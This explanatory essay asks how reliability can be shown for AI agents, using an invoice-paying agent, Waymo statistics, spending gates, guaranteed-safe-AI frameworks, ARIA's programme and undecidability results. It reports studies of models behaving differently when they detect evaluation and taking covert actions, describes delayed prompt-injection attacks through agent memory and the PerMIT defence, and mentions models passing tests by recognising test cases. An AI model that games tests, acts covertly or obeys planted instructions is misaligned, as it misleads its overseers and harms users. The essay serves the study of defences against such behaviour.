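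Ten years later, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles with no one at the wheel by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of all human drivers on the same types of road in the same counties, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts every crash involving one of its moving cars, whoever was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction |
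|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. The human rate would have produced about 58 crashes with a serious injury or a death over that distance, and Waymo's figures imply about three. The comparison may slightly understate Waymo's advantage, since drivers don't report every crash to the police and only the last row corrects for this. But "all human drivers" includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. A study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, which Waymo cites, found that Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles than people driving recent models, so newer cars explain little of the gap. Waymo did the main analysis itself, but the crash reports are public and its methods have passed peer review.

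Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't yet driven enough miles to support a claim about deaths alone. Its total is just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed even with no deaths. (The national rate also includes freeways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out.) It may reach enough miles fairly soon, though. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 11 billion miles was for cars only 20% safer than people. If Waymo cuts deaths by 80%, as it does injuries, the same kind of calculation suggests that about 580 million miles would probably be enough to show a rate below the national one. Waymo (2026) reports a total of 220 million miles at the end of March. At about 51 million miles a quarter, the fleet would reach 580 million around the end of 2027.

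### Why it worked for Waymo

Waymo's record shows that testing can go much further than Kalra and Paddock's figures suggested, at least when the system is far better than what it replaces. It doesn't refute their conclusion about testing before release, because Waymo drove nearly all of these miles on public streets after it had started carrying passengers. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million miles without a driver. Even if there had been no serious injuries in those miles, the rule of three would have given an upper bound on the serious-injury rate of three per million miles, about fourteen times the human rate. The decision to send out cars without drivers therefore had to rest on other evidence, including simulations and miles with a trained driver on board.

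The company could then expand gradually and stop if the crash rate rose. The cars' task was also limited. The figures cover surface streets in five areas with no real snowfall, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars keep to roads mapped in advance. Police reports provided a human baseline. Crashes are also easy to notice, whereas a payment to the wrong account can go undetected for months.

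A firm could copy much of this. While the agent only drafts payments, the clerk's corrections provide a running count of its errors on real invoices, and a wrong draft does almost no harm. After 6,000 drafts without an error, the firm could let the agent pay small sums, and raise the limit as the record grows. It should have someone check a sample of the drafts a second time, because if the clerk misses one error in ten, it will also be missing from the count. For a target of 0.05%, this is probably all the evidence the firm needs, and premise 3 doesn't apply.

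### What breaks the statistics for general agents

The rule of three assumes that the trials are a fair sample of what the system will meet in use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's measured reliability applies only to the environment it was measured in, and that nobody knew how to convert it into a figure for another. Suppose the agent gets three million test invoices right, but one live invoice in a thousand is of a kind that the test set didn't contain, perhaps because the firm has started buying from a new country. The tests give no information about those invoices. If the agent gets them all wrong, its error rate is a thousand times the target. The problem is worse for a general-purpose agent that answers email one day and reorganises a database the next, because there is no fixed set of tasks to sample from.

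Fraudsters deliberately make the sample unfair by trying forgeries until one gets through. Random tests will probably miss a flaw that honest suppliers hardly ever trigger. A firm should hire people to attack the agent first, since they may find the flaw. But if they find nothing, the firm can't calculate a bound by setting *n* to the number of attacks, because those attacks weren't a random sample of what the next attacker will try.

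Updates are a problem even with a perfectly fair sample. Littlewood and Strigini noted that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that running the program for a long time afterwards seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a fix. If the supplier replaces the model every six months, the firm sees at most 12,000 invoices from each version, which supports a bound of one error in 4,000. Waymo's published figures pool all its software versions, which is reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but they can't show that the next version is safe. Waymo relies on a separate safety case for that, a structured argument that it reviews before each release.

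Unlike a car's braking system, a language model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate at which a model's reasoning mentioned that it was probably being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% over one training run. They also found that models took fewer covert actions when they classified the situation as a test than when they classified it as real. Running more tests doesn't solve this problem, because tests that the model recognises only provide evidence of how it behaves in tests. The best remedy is probably to make the test identical to the job, for example by giving the agent live invoices and holding some of the payments for review without telling it which.

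Greater autonomy also makes each trial longer. An agent that pays single invoices gives the firm 2,000 trials a month. If the agent instead runs the whole account unsupervised for a month, and the firm needs to know whether it makes a serious mistake at any point, the month counts as one trial. Showing that 99% of months go well would take 300 months without a serious mistake, or 25 years, unless many similar firms pool their records. Giving the agent more freedom therefore leaves the firm with less evidence when it needs it most.

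METR faces a version of this problem, although it only needs to estimate the task length at which success falls to 50% or 80%. Few of its tasks take a skilled person 16 hours or longer, and it considers horizons beyond that length unreliable. In June 2026 it published three widely different horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not regard them as robust. Adding longer tasks is expensive because human experts have to do them too. Three hundred 16-hour tasks, the minimum for a 99% bound, would take one expert 4,800 hours, even with only one attempt at each.

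### How software became reliable without proof

Yet most of the software that runs banks, telephone networks and airliners works well, though nobody has proved it correct or tested it for 340,000 years. Tony Hoare, a computer scientist who helped found the field of program proof, sought to explain why in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996). He credited ordinary engineering. Companies reviewed designs and inspected code, aimed their tests at likely weak points, removed errors from products already in use, and wrote programs defensively so that one fault didn't bring down the rest. Formal methods had played only a small direct part, though he thought they had given programmers useful concepts.

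Hoare's account doesn't contradict the statistics, because software can be very reliable long before anyone can show that it is. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the Bell telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. The evidence came from the many switches in use. Mass use exposes faults that no laboratory would find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each appeared only once in 5,000 years of running, but with 260,000 copies in use, such a fault turns up about once a week.

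AI agents also get this benefit, because millions of people use the same few models and report what goes wrong. Defensive programming also applies to them, since payment limits, holds and logs are conventional software that engineers can inspect and test. Hoare's answer is therefore a good reply to the claim that proof is the only route to reliability.

Inspection and repair carry over less well to neural networks. A reviewer can read a program's source code and see what it does with a duplicate invoice, but nobody can yet read a large neural network's billions of numerical weights in that way. A programmer can usually fix a bug by changing a few lines, but retraining a model to handle duplicate invoices may also change how it handles credit notes. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that even some large conventional systems eventually reach a point where a fix is as likely to do harm as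 good.

Learning from live failures also requires that people can recover from them. When a word processor crashed, its user lost an hour's work, and the manufacturer fixed the fault in the next version. A firm can learn from a misdirected $500 payment in much the same way. But if an agent's first serious failure could empty the account, the firm would need evidence of reliability that doesn't depend on waiting for that failure.

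## How would a mathematical guarantee for an AI system work?

One way to stop an agent from emptying the account is to put a small conventional program, a gate, between it and the bank. If its 2,000 monthly invoices average $1,000, the firm pays out about $100,000 each working day and might set the gate's limit at $120,000 a day. The agent has no password for the bank and can only send payment requests to the gate.

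The gate keeps a running total of the payments it has released since midnight. When a request arrives, the gate rejects it if the amount is zero or negative. Otherwise, it checks whether the running total plus the amount is at most $120,000. If so, the gate records the new total and sends the payment. If not, it rejects the request.

The firm can prove by induction that the total never exceeds the limit. This means showing that the total starts within the limit and that no request can take it over. In the proof, *S*ₖ is the total after *k* requests, *L* is the limit and *a* is the amount of the next request.

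- **Start.** *S*₀ = 0, which is below *L*.
- **Step.** Suppose *S*ₖ ≤ *L*. If the gate refuses the next request, the total doesn't change, so *S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ ≤ *L*. If the gate accepts it, then *S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ + *a*, and the gate accepts only when that sum is at most *L*.

The total therefore stays within the limit after any number of requests. This argument doesn't depend on how the language model behaves, so the result holds even if the model misreads every invoice or a fraudster takes control of it. Unlike the firm's test results, the result also still applies if the firm changes models.

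### What the proof leaves open

The agent can still pay the wrong supplier. A fraudster who controlled it could take $120,000 a day without breaking the rule, or $3.6 million if nobody checked for 30 days. The agent could also pay the same bill twice, or pay nobody, since a total of zero is within the limit.

The proof also depends on a trusted base, which is the set of conditions it assumes without proving. The gate must be the only route to the bank, and the bank must pay each request exactly once and in the right currency. The gate must also handle one request at a time. Suppose it has released $110,000 when two requests for $8,000 each arrive together. If two copies of the gate both read the old total before either updates it, each calculates a new total of $118,000 and sends its payment, bringing the amount paid to $126,000.

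Even the check for negative amounts matters. Without it, the agent could request a payment of minus $50,000, which the bank would ignore but the gate would subtract from its running total. The agent could then pay out $50,000 more than the limit. The induction would still correctly show that the running total never exceeds *L*, but that total would no longer be the amount paid.

The firm can add more rules of this kind. If the gate refuses payments to any account that isn't on an approved list, a similar induction shows that no money goes to an unlisted account. A fraudster would then have to get an account onto the list. To show that this is unlikely, the firm has to reason about how fraudsters, suppliers and clerks behave, which it can't learn from the gate's code.

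### World model, specification and verifier

Guaranteed safe AI, the framework that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, generalises this kind of reasoning. Its world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, its safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and its verifier shows with what certainty the AI meets the specification, assuming the world model is correct. Without a world model, a developer can prove only how the system's outputs relate to its inputs. Such a proof can cover the spending limit, which restricts outputs, but not a rule about consequences such as "no money reaches a fraudster".

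In its probabilistic form, the guarantee is

for every *m* in *M*: Pr(*π* violates *φ* in *m*) ≤ *ε*.

- *π* is the AI's policy, the rule by which it chooses its next action from everything it has observed and done so far.
- *m* is a world model. For each state of the world and each action, it gives the possible next states and observations, with their probabilities.
- *M* is the set of world models that the developers consider possible.
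- *φ* is the safety specification.
- *ε* is the highest acceptable probability of a violation, such as one in a million.

The words "for every" mean that the bound must hold in the worst model in the set. This covers what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can put a meaningful probability on the possibilities. The paper's formal definition also lets a single world model return a set of probability distributions. Developers can use this to model people, for example by listing what a supplier might do without saying how likely each action is.

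Suppose the firm's specification is that no payment reaches a fraudster this month. The firm assumes that at most 20 forged invoices will arrive, and that each has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past its checks. *M* then contains every model that fits these assumptions. In the worst of these models, the chance that at least one forgery succeeds is at most 20 in 10,000, so the guarantee holds with *ε* = 0.2%. But if fraudsters send 200 forgeries, the real world isn't in *M*, and the firm no longer has a guarantee.

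Dalrymple and colleagues also show how errors in the world model weaken a proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most *δ* at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for *n* steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − *δ*)ⁿ. The same formula gives an agent's chance of finishing a long job. A model that is wrong about one payment in 10,000 supports a guarantee of only 82% over 2,000 payments. For a 99% guarantee, the model could be wrong about at most one payment in 200,000, and by the rule of three the firm would need 600,000 checks without an error to show that. So a proof that depends on a world model doesn't remove the sampling problem, though checking a model's predictions may be easier than checking an agent's every action.

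How much the world model has to cover varies greatly with the task. One of the paper's examples is an AI that translates programs between programming languages. The specification requires the new program to do the same as the old one and to lack certain classes of security hole, so the world model only has to describe the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. An AI that proposes ways to stabilise the climate, another of the paper's examples, would need a model of how the climate responds to each intervention. The framework gives both tasks the same structure, but only the translation task is within reach of existing methods, at least for simple programs.

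The framework also includes precautions in case the model is wrong. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a trustworthy backup system if they diverge. A backup is useful because switching the AI off isn't always safe, for example when it is controlling a moving car. Developers can also verify the system for a limited time, after which it stops unless they verify it again. The firm might do this one day at a time, so that the model has to predict only the next day's invoices.

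### How strong is each component?

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The table below condenses their three scales.

| Component | Weaker levels | Middle levels | Stronger levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none, only assumptions implicit in the training data; 1: a trained black-box simulator | 2: machine-learned causal models that people can test against their own; 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models with a proof that they follow from physical laws; 5: none, because the specification covers every possible world |
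| Specification (0–7) | 0: none; 1: human judges' intuitions; 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 3: hand-written formal rules for limited properties; 4: formal logic that relies on neural networks to recognise some concepts; 5: rules that AI writes and people audit | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive safety properties; 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | 0: none; 1–3: tests, from improvised to randomised; 4–5: automated searches for failures | 6–7: methods that would cover every input if they ran forever | 8: a known limit on how much remains unchecked; 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure, including proof; 10: a proof short enough for people to read |

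They think a strong guarantee requires a verifier of level 8 or above. Developers now rely mainly on tests and attempts to break their own models, and these methods reach level 5 at most.

A developer can mix levels within one system, for example by modelling a sensor much more rigorously than the people around it. Raising the score on one scale can also lower it on another. The spending gate scores about 5 for its world model, because the rule holds however suppliers behave, and 10 for its verifier, because anyone can follow the proof, but its specification is only at level 3. A specification that ruled out paying the wrong supplier would require a model of people's behaviour, which would probably lower the world model to level 2 or 3. High scores for two components can therefore mean that the specification requires very little of the system.

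### Letting an untrusted AI find the proof

The proof for the spending gate takes a few lines, but proofs of more useful properties can be far longer and take experts years to write. An AI could search for these proofs instead, and nobody has to trust the AI as long as a simple program can check the proofs it finds.

This works because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Suppose a supplier asks for $18,204.17 to settle some of its 40 open invoices but doesn't say which. There are about a trillion possible combinations, but once the agent names the invoices, the checker only has to add them up and compare the total with the amount requested.

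The procedure has four steps:

1. People write the rule and a small program that checks proofs.
2. The untrusted AI proposes an action, or a piece of software, together with a proof that it obeys the rule.
3. The checker confirms that each step of the proof is valid and that the proof is about this particular action and this rule.
4. If the proof passes, the system carries out the action. Otherwise nothing happens.

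A bad proof makes the AI less useful but doesn't make the system less safe. For example, if the AI can't find a proof for a harmless payment, it can't make the payment. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody needs to understand the AI's internal workings, because the guarantee depends on the action passing the check.

George Necula and Peter Lee introduced this pattern in the 1990s under the name proof-carrying code. They wanted to run a stranger's program inside the core of an operating system, where one bad memory access can crash the whole machine. The stranger also supplies a proof that the program reads and writes only the memory it is allowed to use. The operating system checks the proof once, before the program first runs, and can then run the program at full speed without monitoring it. If someone alters the program after the proof is written, the system rejects it unless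 the proof still fits, in which case the altered program is also safe.

Tegmark and Omohundro applied the idea to advanced AI and extended it to hardware. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of their chips, which the proofs didn't cover. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, Tegmark and Omohundro propose building sensors, memory and processors with proofs based on physics, and combining these into larger systems whose proofs rely on those of the parts. They suggest fairly modest early products, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, a DNA synthesiser that can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area.

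Omohundro has since described his aim more narrowly, as making infrastructure safe against attacks by AI. He wants software without security holes and hardware that doesn't leak secrets, designed so that a specified class of adversary provably can't break them. Some readers have taken the goal to be broader, a proof that an advanced AI will always behave safely. For the firm, this is the difference between proving that the agent can't overdraw the account and proving that it is honest. The narrower aim is much more achievable, because engineers can design a payment gate with proof in mind, which nobody has managed for a large language model. It also protects less, because an AI could do harm outside the protected infrastructure. Omohundro accepts that an AI hiding from oversight could be a huge problem.

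Engineers often prove that a physical system has a property by finding a certificate, a mathematical object whose existence implies that property. One kind is an energy-like quantity that decreases at every step, which shows that the system will settle down, as a marble does in a bowl. Finding such a quantity by hand may be hopeless for a power grid controlled by a neural network. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann proposes training another neural network to find it and having a small trusted program check the result.

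Checkers could also help to train AI systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple argues that a model is less able to cheat a proof checker than a set of tests. A program can pass a test by recognising the test cases, but a proof has to cover every case. This advantage applies only to what the specification requires, so a model trained on the firm's spending rule could learn to satisfy it by never paying anyone.

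### Bengio's bound on the probability of harm

Often there is no proof to check. The available evidence can make it more or less probable that a supplier's new bank details are genuine, for example, but can't prove it. For such cases, Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning researcher and co-author of the framework paper, proposes estimating a bound on the probability of harm and blocking any action whose bound is too high.

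His approach uses Bayesian inference, which weights each candidate theory by how well it explains the data and how plausible it was beforehand. Suppose an email asks the agent to pay a supplier at a new account. One theory, with a weight of 99%, is that the supplier has changed banks, in which case paying has a 0.1% chance of causing harm. The other, with a weight of 1%, is that a fraudster has taken over the supplier's email, which raises the chance to 90%. The weighted average chance of harm is about 1%, so a firm that tolerates a 2% risk would pay.

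The average is reasonable if the weights are right, but a small error in them can matter a great deal. Bengio and colleagues have therefore looked for bounds based on the most dangerous theory that is still plausible. If the firm counts any theory with a weight above 0.5% as plausible, it has to consider the fraud theory, so the bound rises to 90% and the payment waits for a clerk. This method is safer but depends heavily on the cutoff. A very low cutoff will always admit some alarming theory, so the agent will never pay anyone, while a high one may exclude the true theory. The bound also fails if the true theory was never among the candidates.

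The calculation is also hard because there are usually far too many theories to weigh exactly, so Bengio would train a neural network to approximate the weights. More computation should improve the approximation. But inference that is only sure to converge in the long run is at level 6 of Dalrymple and colleagues' verifier scale, below the level 8 they require for a strong guarantee. A firm that has to decide this afternoon can't wait for convergence, so it would also need to know how far off the current estimate might be.

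### Proved rules for agents that remember

Some agents keep notes from one session to the next. An attacker can hide an instruction in a web page or document, which the agent saves and then follows weeks later. To prevent this, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, put a gate between an agent and its memory, and proved that the gate works as intended.

PerMIT uses two language models. The protected model plans the work and uses tools, but it can't read outside material unless it has been approved. A quarantined model can read untrusted material but can't use tools. When the protected model needs an untrusted value, such as a bank account number, it receives only a label for it. To use the value in a sensitive action, the protected model has to go through a confirmation step that displays the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction. A person or another language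 model then accepts or rejects it.

Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this design. First, a value can reach a sensitive tool only if the user typed it, or if the user or a verifier acting for the user approved that exact value for that tool. Second, if two runs differ only in the untrusted content in memory, and the confirmation screens and decisions are the same in both, the protected model behaves identically. Hidden text can therefore influence the agent only through what the screens display. The proofs cover runs of any length and any strategy the model might follow. Lean has checked them for the single-user version.

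On Trojan Hippo, a benchmark of delayed attacks through memory, Jiang and colleagues observed no successful attacks, whether the model verified values itself or lightweight verifiers did. The theorems show that every attack has to pass through the confirmation step, but whether a language model makes the right decision there has to be tested. The benchmark result is evidence that it does, although the test covered only a fixed set of attacks.

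If the firm's agent used PerMIT, a forged letter with a new account number could sit harmlessly in its memory until someone confirmed the number. If a clerk believed the letter and confirmed it, the money would still go to the fraudster, and neither theorem would be violated. Approval can also be reused, because it covers a value and a tool but not the purpose or other details of the payment. Once the clerk has confirmed supplier A's account number, the agent could send supplier B's money there. This is a gap in what the theorems cover, not an error in their proofs. To close it, the firm would need to add a rule tying each account to its owner, just as it added the approved list.

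A gate that is too strict can also make an agent useless. Jiang and colleagues mention another group's automated evaluation in which CaMeL, an earlier design that isolates untrusted content, scored zero for usefulness. PerMIT reduces this problem by letting people share approvals. Once enough users have confirmed a piece of information, others can use it without checking it again. In a trial with up to 90 agents and no people, none of the planted instructions tested gained this status, and new agents with access to the shared knowledge did significantly better on telecom support tasks. However, the safety of shared approvals depends on further assumptions, including ones about how often verifiers make mistakes and how many fake identities an attacker controls.

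### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public test of these ideas is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. Dalrymple designed it and was its first director. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. According to Ammann, its aim was to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The programme's leaders also hoped to build consensus that powerful AI should act in the world only through a verifiable "gatekeeper", a much more ambitious version of the firm's payment gate.

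The original plan had three parts. Mathematicians and computer scientists would develop languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs. ARIA funded 22 projects on the theory alone. A new machine-learning organisation would build AI that could use these tools. Other teams would apply the results to problems such as balancing a power grid or planning clinical trials. There were nine of these teams, according to University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

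The machine-learning part never started. ARIA offered a single £18 million grant with a deadline of 1 October 2025, but cancelled the call before choosing a winner. Dalrymple explained in November 2025 that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire most of the skills the programme needed, so a team dedicated to developing those skills would add much less. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools.

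ARIA then cut back the applications. *Safeguarded AI* says the agency had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI than open access through a chat interface. That plan assumed that developers might hold back high-risk models, and ARIA concluded that they hadn't. It cancelled the second round of funding for physical applications such as power grids, but let existing projects finish. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped him run the programme, took over as director.

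In her thesis of May 2026, she judges timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before and aims instead to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. In *Safeguarded AI*, she cites earlier work by the American defence research agency DARPA in which software with formally verified components withstood sustained attacks, even on a helicopter with people aboard. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* announced £20 million for teams working in eight-week sprints, so that they could adjust their goals as AI improved. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026), the call also included £2–3 million for a team that would use AI to attack systems. This is sensible because attackers tend to target whatever a proof leaves in the trusted base. ARIA eventually gave £22 million to eight projects, whose targets range from software that contains AI agents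 to code that runs on millions of Android devices.

These changes bring the programme closer to Omohundro's narrower aim, because most of the new work is about proving software secure rather than predicting what an AI will do to the world. They weaken the hope that governments and developers will make proof a condition of deployment, which the strongest version of premise 4 would require. They are not evidence that a gatekeeper would fail, since ARIA cancelled the grant before choosing a team to build one.

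ARIA's account of the programme describes work in progress and reports no measured guarantee for a working system. One team, working on pharmaceutical supply chains, has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, modelled supply processes mathematically and identified promising applications. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test these applications.

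## Can the behaviour of a large neural network be proved?

The spending gate and PerMIT restrict a language model from the outside. The firm still relies on the model to match an invoice to the right order and to notice a forgery, and neither proof covers those tasks. A proof about the model itself would be far more useful, but several authors argue that it is impossible in principle. They build on theorems from 70 to 100 years ago about the limits of logic and computation.

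### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property. The only exceptions are properties that all programs have or that none have. Behaviour here means which outputs a program gives for which inputs. Properties of a program's text, such as its length, are easy to decide.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the firm had a perfect checker that could determine, for any payment program, whether it would ever pay a fraudster. To find out whether an unrelated program, *M*, ever finishes running, the firm could write a payment program that first runs *M* and sends a dollar to a fraudster only if *M* finishes. This payment program is safe exactly when *M* runs forever, so the checker would also show whether *M* finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program,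 so the perfect checker can't exist.

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that answers correctly for every program. The firm needs a proof about just the program it runs, and the proof for the spending gate took a few lines. The theorem also allows a checker that sometimes gives up. A checker that approves only the programs it can prove safe will never approve an unsafe one, though it will reject some safe ones.

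### A program that contradicts its examiner

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent all at once. Their definitions are strict:

- A system is **safe** if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- It is **trusted** if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an **AGI** only if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

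Suppose a system *A* examines programs and reports whether they always finish. Panigrahy and Sharan write a program *G* that runs *A* on *G* itself. If *A* answers that *G* always finishes, *G* goes into an endless loop. If *A* gives any other answer, *G* stops at once. A safe *A* can't answer that *G* always finishes, because that answer would then be false. It must give another answer, so *G* finishes, and anyone who assumes *A* is safe can prove this in a few lines. *A* fails to solve a problem that a human can solve, so it isn't an AGI. This version assumes that *A* always answers and always gives the same answer. The full proof removes both assumptions by having *G* inspect a record of *A*'s computation instead.

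This result depends largely on the definition of AGI, which requires success on every problem, including one built from the system's own answers. People would fail the same test. Imagine a program that asks Alice, an expert programmer, whether it will finish, then loops forever if she says yes and stops otherwise. If Alice never makes false claims, she can't say yes, while her colleague Bob can see that the program will stop. Few people would conclude that Alice lacks general intelligence. Panigrahy and Sharan say they don't claim that human reasoning is superior, and they accept that a safe, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

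Retraining *A* to handle *G* doesn't solve the problem, because someone can write a new *G* for the retrained system. A time limit doesn't help much either. For any limit of *T* steps, there is a program with a short proof that it won't finish in time, but *A* has to compute for nearly *T* steps before it can give that answer. The problem also remains if *A* only has to be calibrated to within 25 percentage points, since some program then finishes at least 99% of the time and *A* still always abstains on it.

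The theorem limits what a verified system can do. The invoice agent, for example, would have to answer "don't know" to some questions about programs that consult it, which would do the firm no harm. The theorem doesn't make verification harder, because it assumes a system that is already safe and trusted, and it applies equally whether that trust comes from tests or from proof.

### A system that rewrites itself

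Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues more broadly that a system can't be both fully general and certifiably safe, and that better engineering will never change this.

For a system that doesn't change, he relies on Rice's theorem, and therefore assumes a verifier that must handle every program. He answers the possible objection that real computers are finite by citing a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. It shows that no algorithm can list all the statements that hold in every finite structure. This matters only to someone who wants a single certificate for finite computers of every possible size. He concedes that an exhaustive search would settle the question for one fixed finite system, although it could take an impossibly long time.

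His main concern is a system that modifies itself. He represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor, and he shows that for many such rules no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the update leaves its safety status unchanged. This again applies Rice's theorem, but to a different property. He then concludes that even when a program is known to be safe, no algorithm can tell whether its next version will be safe, so only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

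This last step doesn't follow, as his own example shows. In the example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the update deletes every answer except the one for input 0. No program is safe after that update, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. The undecidable question in the example is whether the *original* program was safe, which the conclusion takes as known. Other update rules do make the next version's safety undecidable, but a developer can avoid using them. His conclusion depends on the assumption that the system may rewrite itself in any way a computer can carry out.

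Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem need not apply to a system limited to a small set of permitted changes, though such a system loses some capacity for self-improvement. But he also treats unrestricted self-modification as part of what makes a system general. By that standard, a language model with fixed weights is narrow no matter how many tasks it can do, and the conflict between safety and generality is partly a matter of definition.

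He also proves that a system can always fool a checker that tests it on a finite set of inputs, by behaving well on those inputs and badly elsewhere. This is a fair warning about testing, but he extends it to every checker that finishes in finite time, on the grounds that none can inspect infinitely many inputs. A proof by induction can cover infinitely many inputs without inspecting each one. The proof for the spending gate covers every possible sequence of requests because it reasons about the gate's rule. He also argues that a supervisor must be as capable as the system it supervises, but a proof checker need not be, because it only has to follow a proof that someone else has found.

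### Does every safe system have a proof?

Omohundro replies to results like these that engineers choose what to build, so they can design systems to be easy to verify and refuse to run anything without a proof. This is a good answer to Rice's theorem, and the spending gate works this way. It helps less with a large neural network, because training sets the weights and nobody designs them with a proof in mind.

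He also makes a stronger claim, based on Gödel's completeness theorem, that if a system is safe, a proof of its safety must exist. But the theorem guarantees proofs only for statements that hold in every model of the axioms (any structure that fits them, including structures nobody had in mind when writing them). A system can be safe in fact without being safe in every model, so the theorem does not guarantee that every safe system has a proof of its safety.

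For example, someone could write a payment program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and pays a fraudster as soon as it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to settle since 1742, there is no such number. If the conjecture is true, the program is safe. But the Peano axioms, the usual axioms of arithmetic, also hold in structures with extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. If one of those structures contains an exception to the conjecture, no proof from these axioms can show that the program is safe, even if it would never pay a fraudster on a real computer.

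Nobody knows whether Goldbach's conjecture is like this. Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 implies that, for any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic and that a computer could list, some statements of the same form are like this. This is compatible with the completeness theorem, which concerns what holds in all the structures that fit the axioms, because the incompleteness theorem concerns the ordinary numbers alone. (Gumbau Mezquita confuses this point when he writes that first-order logic, the logic of the completeness theorem, is too weak to contain Peano arithmetic. Logicians normally state the Peano axioms in that logic.) Developers can add axioms to prove a statement that the original set could not, but the larger set will leave other statements unprovable.

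Omohundro's claim holds for a finite machine that the axioms describe completely, such as a trained network running on a computer. The important questions are how long the proof would be and how hard it would be to find.

### Why checking a fixed network is expensive

A trained network is a fixed formula, often built from units called ReLUs, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. Once a verifier has fixed which units pass on their input and which output zero, the remaining arithmetic is linear, and standard methods can check whether any input in a bounded range breaks a rule. A network with *n* ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ such combinations, so the search always ends and Rice's theorem doesn't apply.

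But 2ⁿ grows very fast. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes ACAS Xu, a long-used set of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each network has only 300 units, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Verifiers can handle these networks because they rule out most combinations in bulk.

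No known method can quickly prove the behaviour of every neural network. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that finding an input that makes a ReLU network break a given rule is NP-complete. One can check a proposed input quickly, but a fast method for finding such inputs in all cases would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

The proof hides a logic puzzle inside a network. In the puzzle, called 3-SAT, one has to choose true or false for each of several variables so that every clause holds, where a clause is something like "*a* or *b* or not *c*". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single unit can test this clause:

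ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*).

The unit outputs 1 when *a* and *b* are false and *c* is true, the only case in which the clause fails, and 0 otherwise. With one such unit for each clause, the outputs add up to zero exactly when all the clauses hold. The network's inputs can also be fractions. The expression *x* − 2 ReLU(*x* − ½) detects these because it is zero when *x* is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Adding it up over all the inputs gives a second total. Finding out whether both totals can be zero at once means solving the puzzle. The competition uses 100 networks of this general design, half with a solution and half without, to test whether verifiers give correct answers.

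Someone can show that a network is unsafe by running it on one bad input, but to show that it's safe, a verifier has to rule out bad behaviour on every input. Most complexity theorists believe that some true safety claims have no short proof. This limits the plan to have an untrusted AI find a proof and a simple program check it, because the program still has to read the whole proof. However, NP-completeness describes only the worst case, and networks trained for ordinary jobs may be much easier to verify than networks built to encode puzzles.

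An agent also runs its network many times, reading its own earlier output, using tools and keeping notes, so its possible behaviours multiply with each step. An agent with unlimited memory can compute anything a program can, so by Rice's theorem no general method can decide, for every such agent, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property.

### Bounds that are too loose

To avoid going through all the combinations, verifiers compute limits on what each unit can output. Consider a tiny network with two inputs, *x*₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and *x*₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, whose output is

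ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂).

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network:

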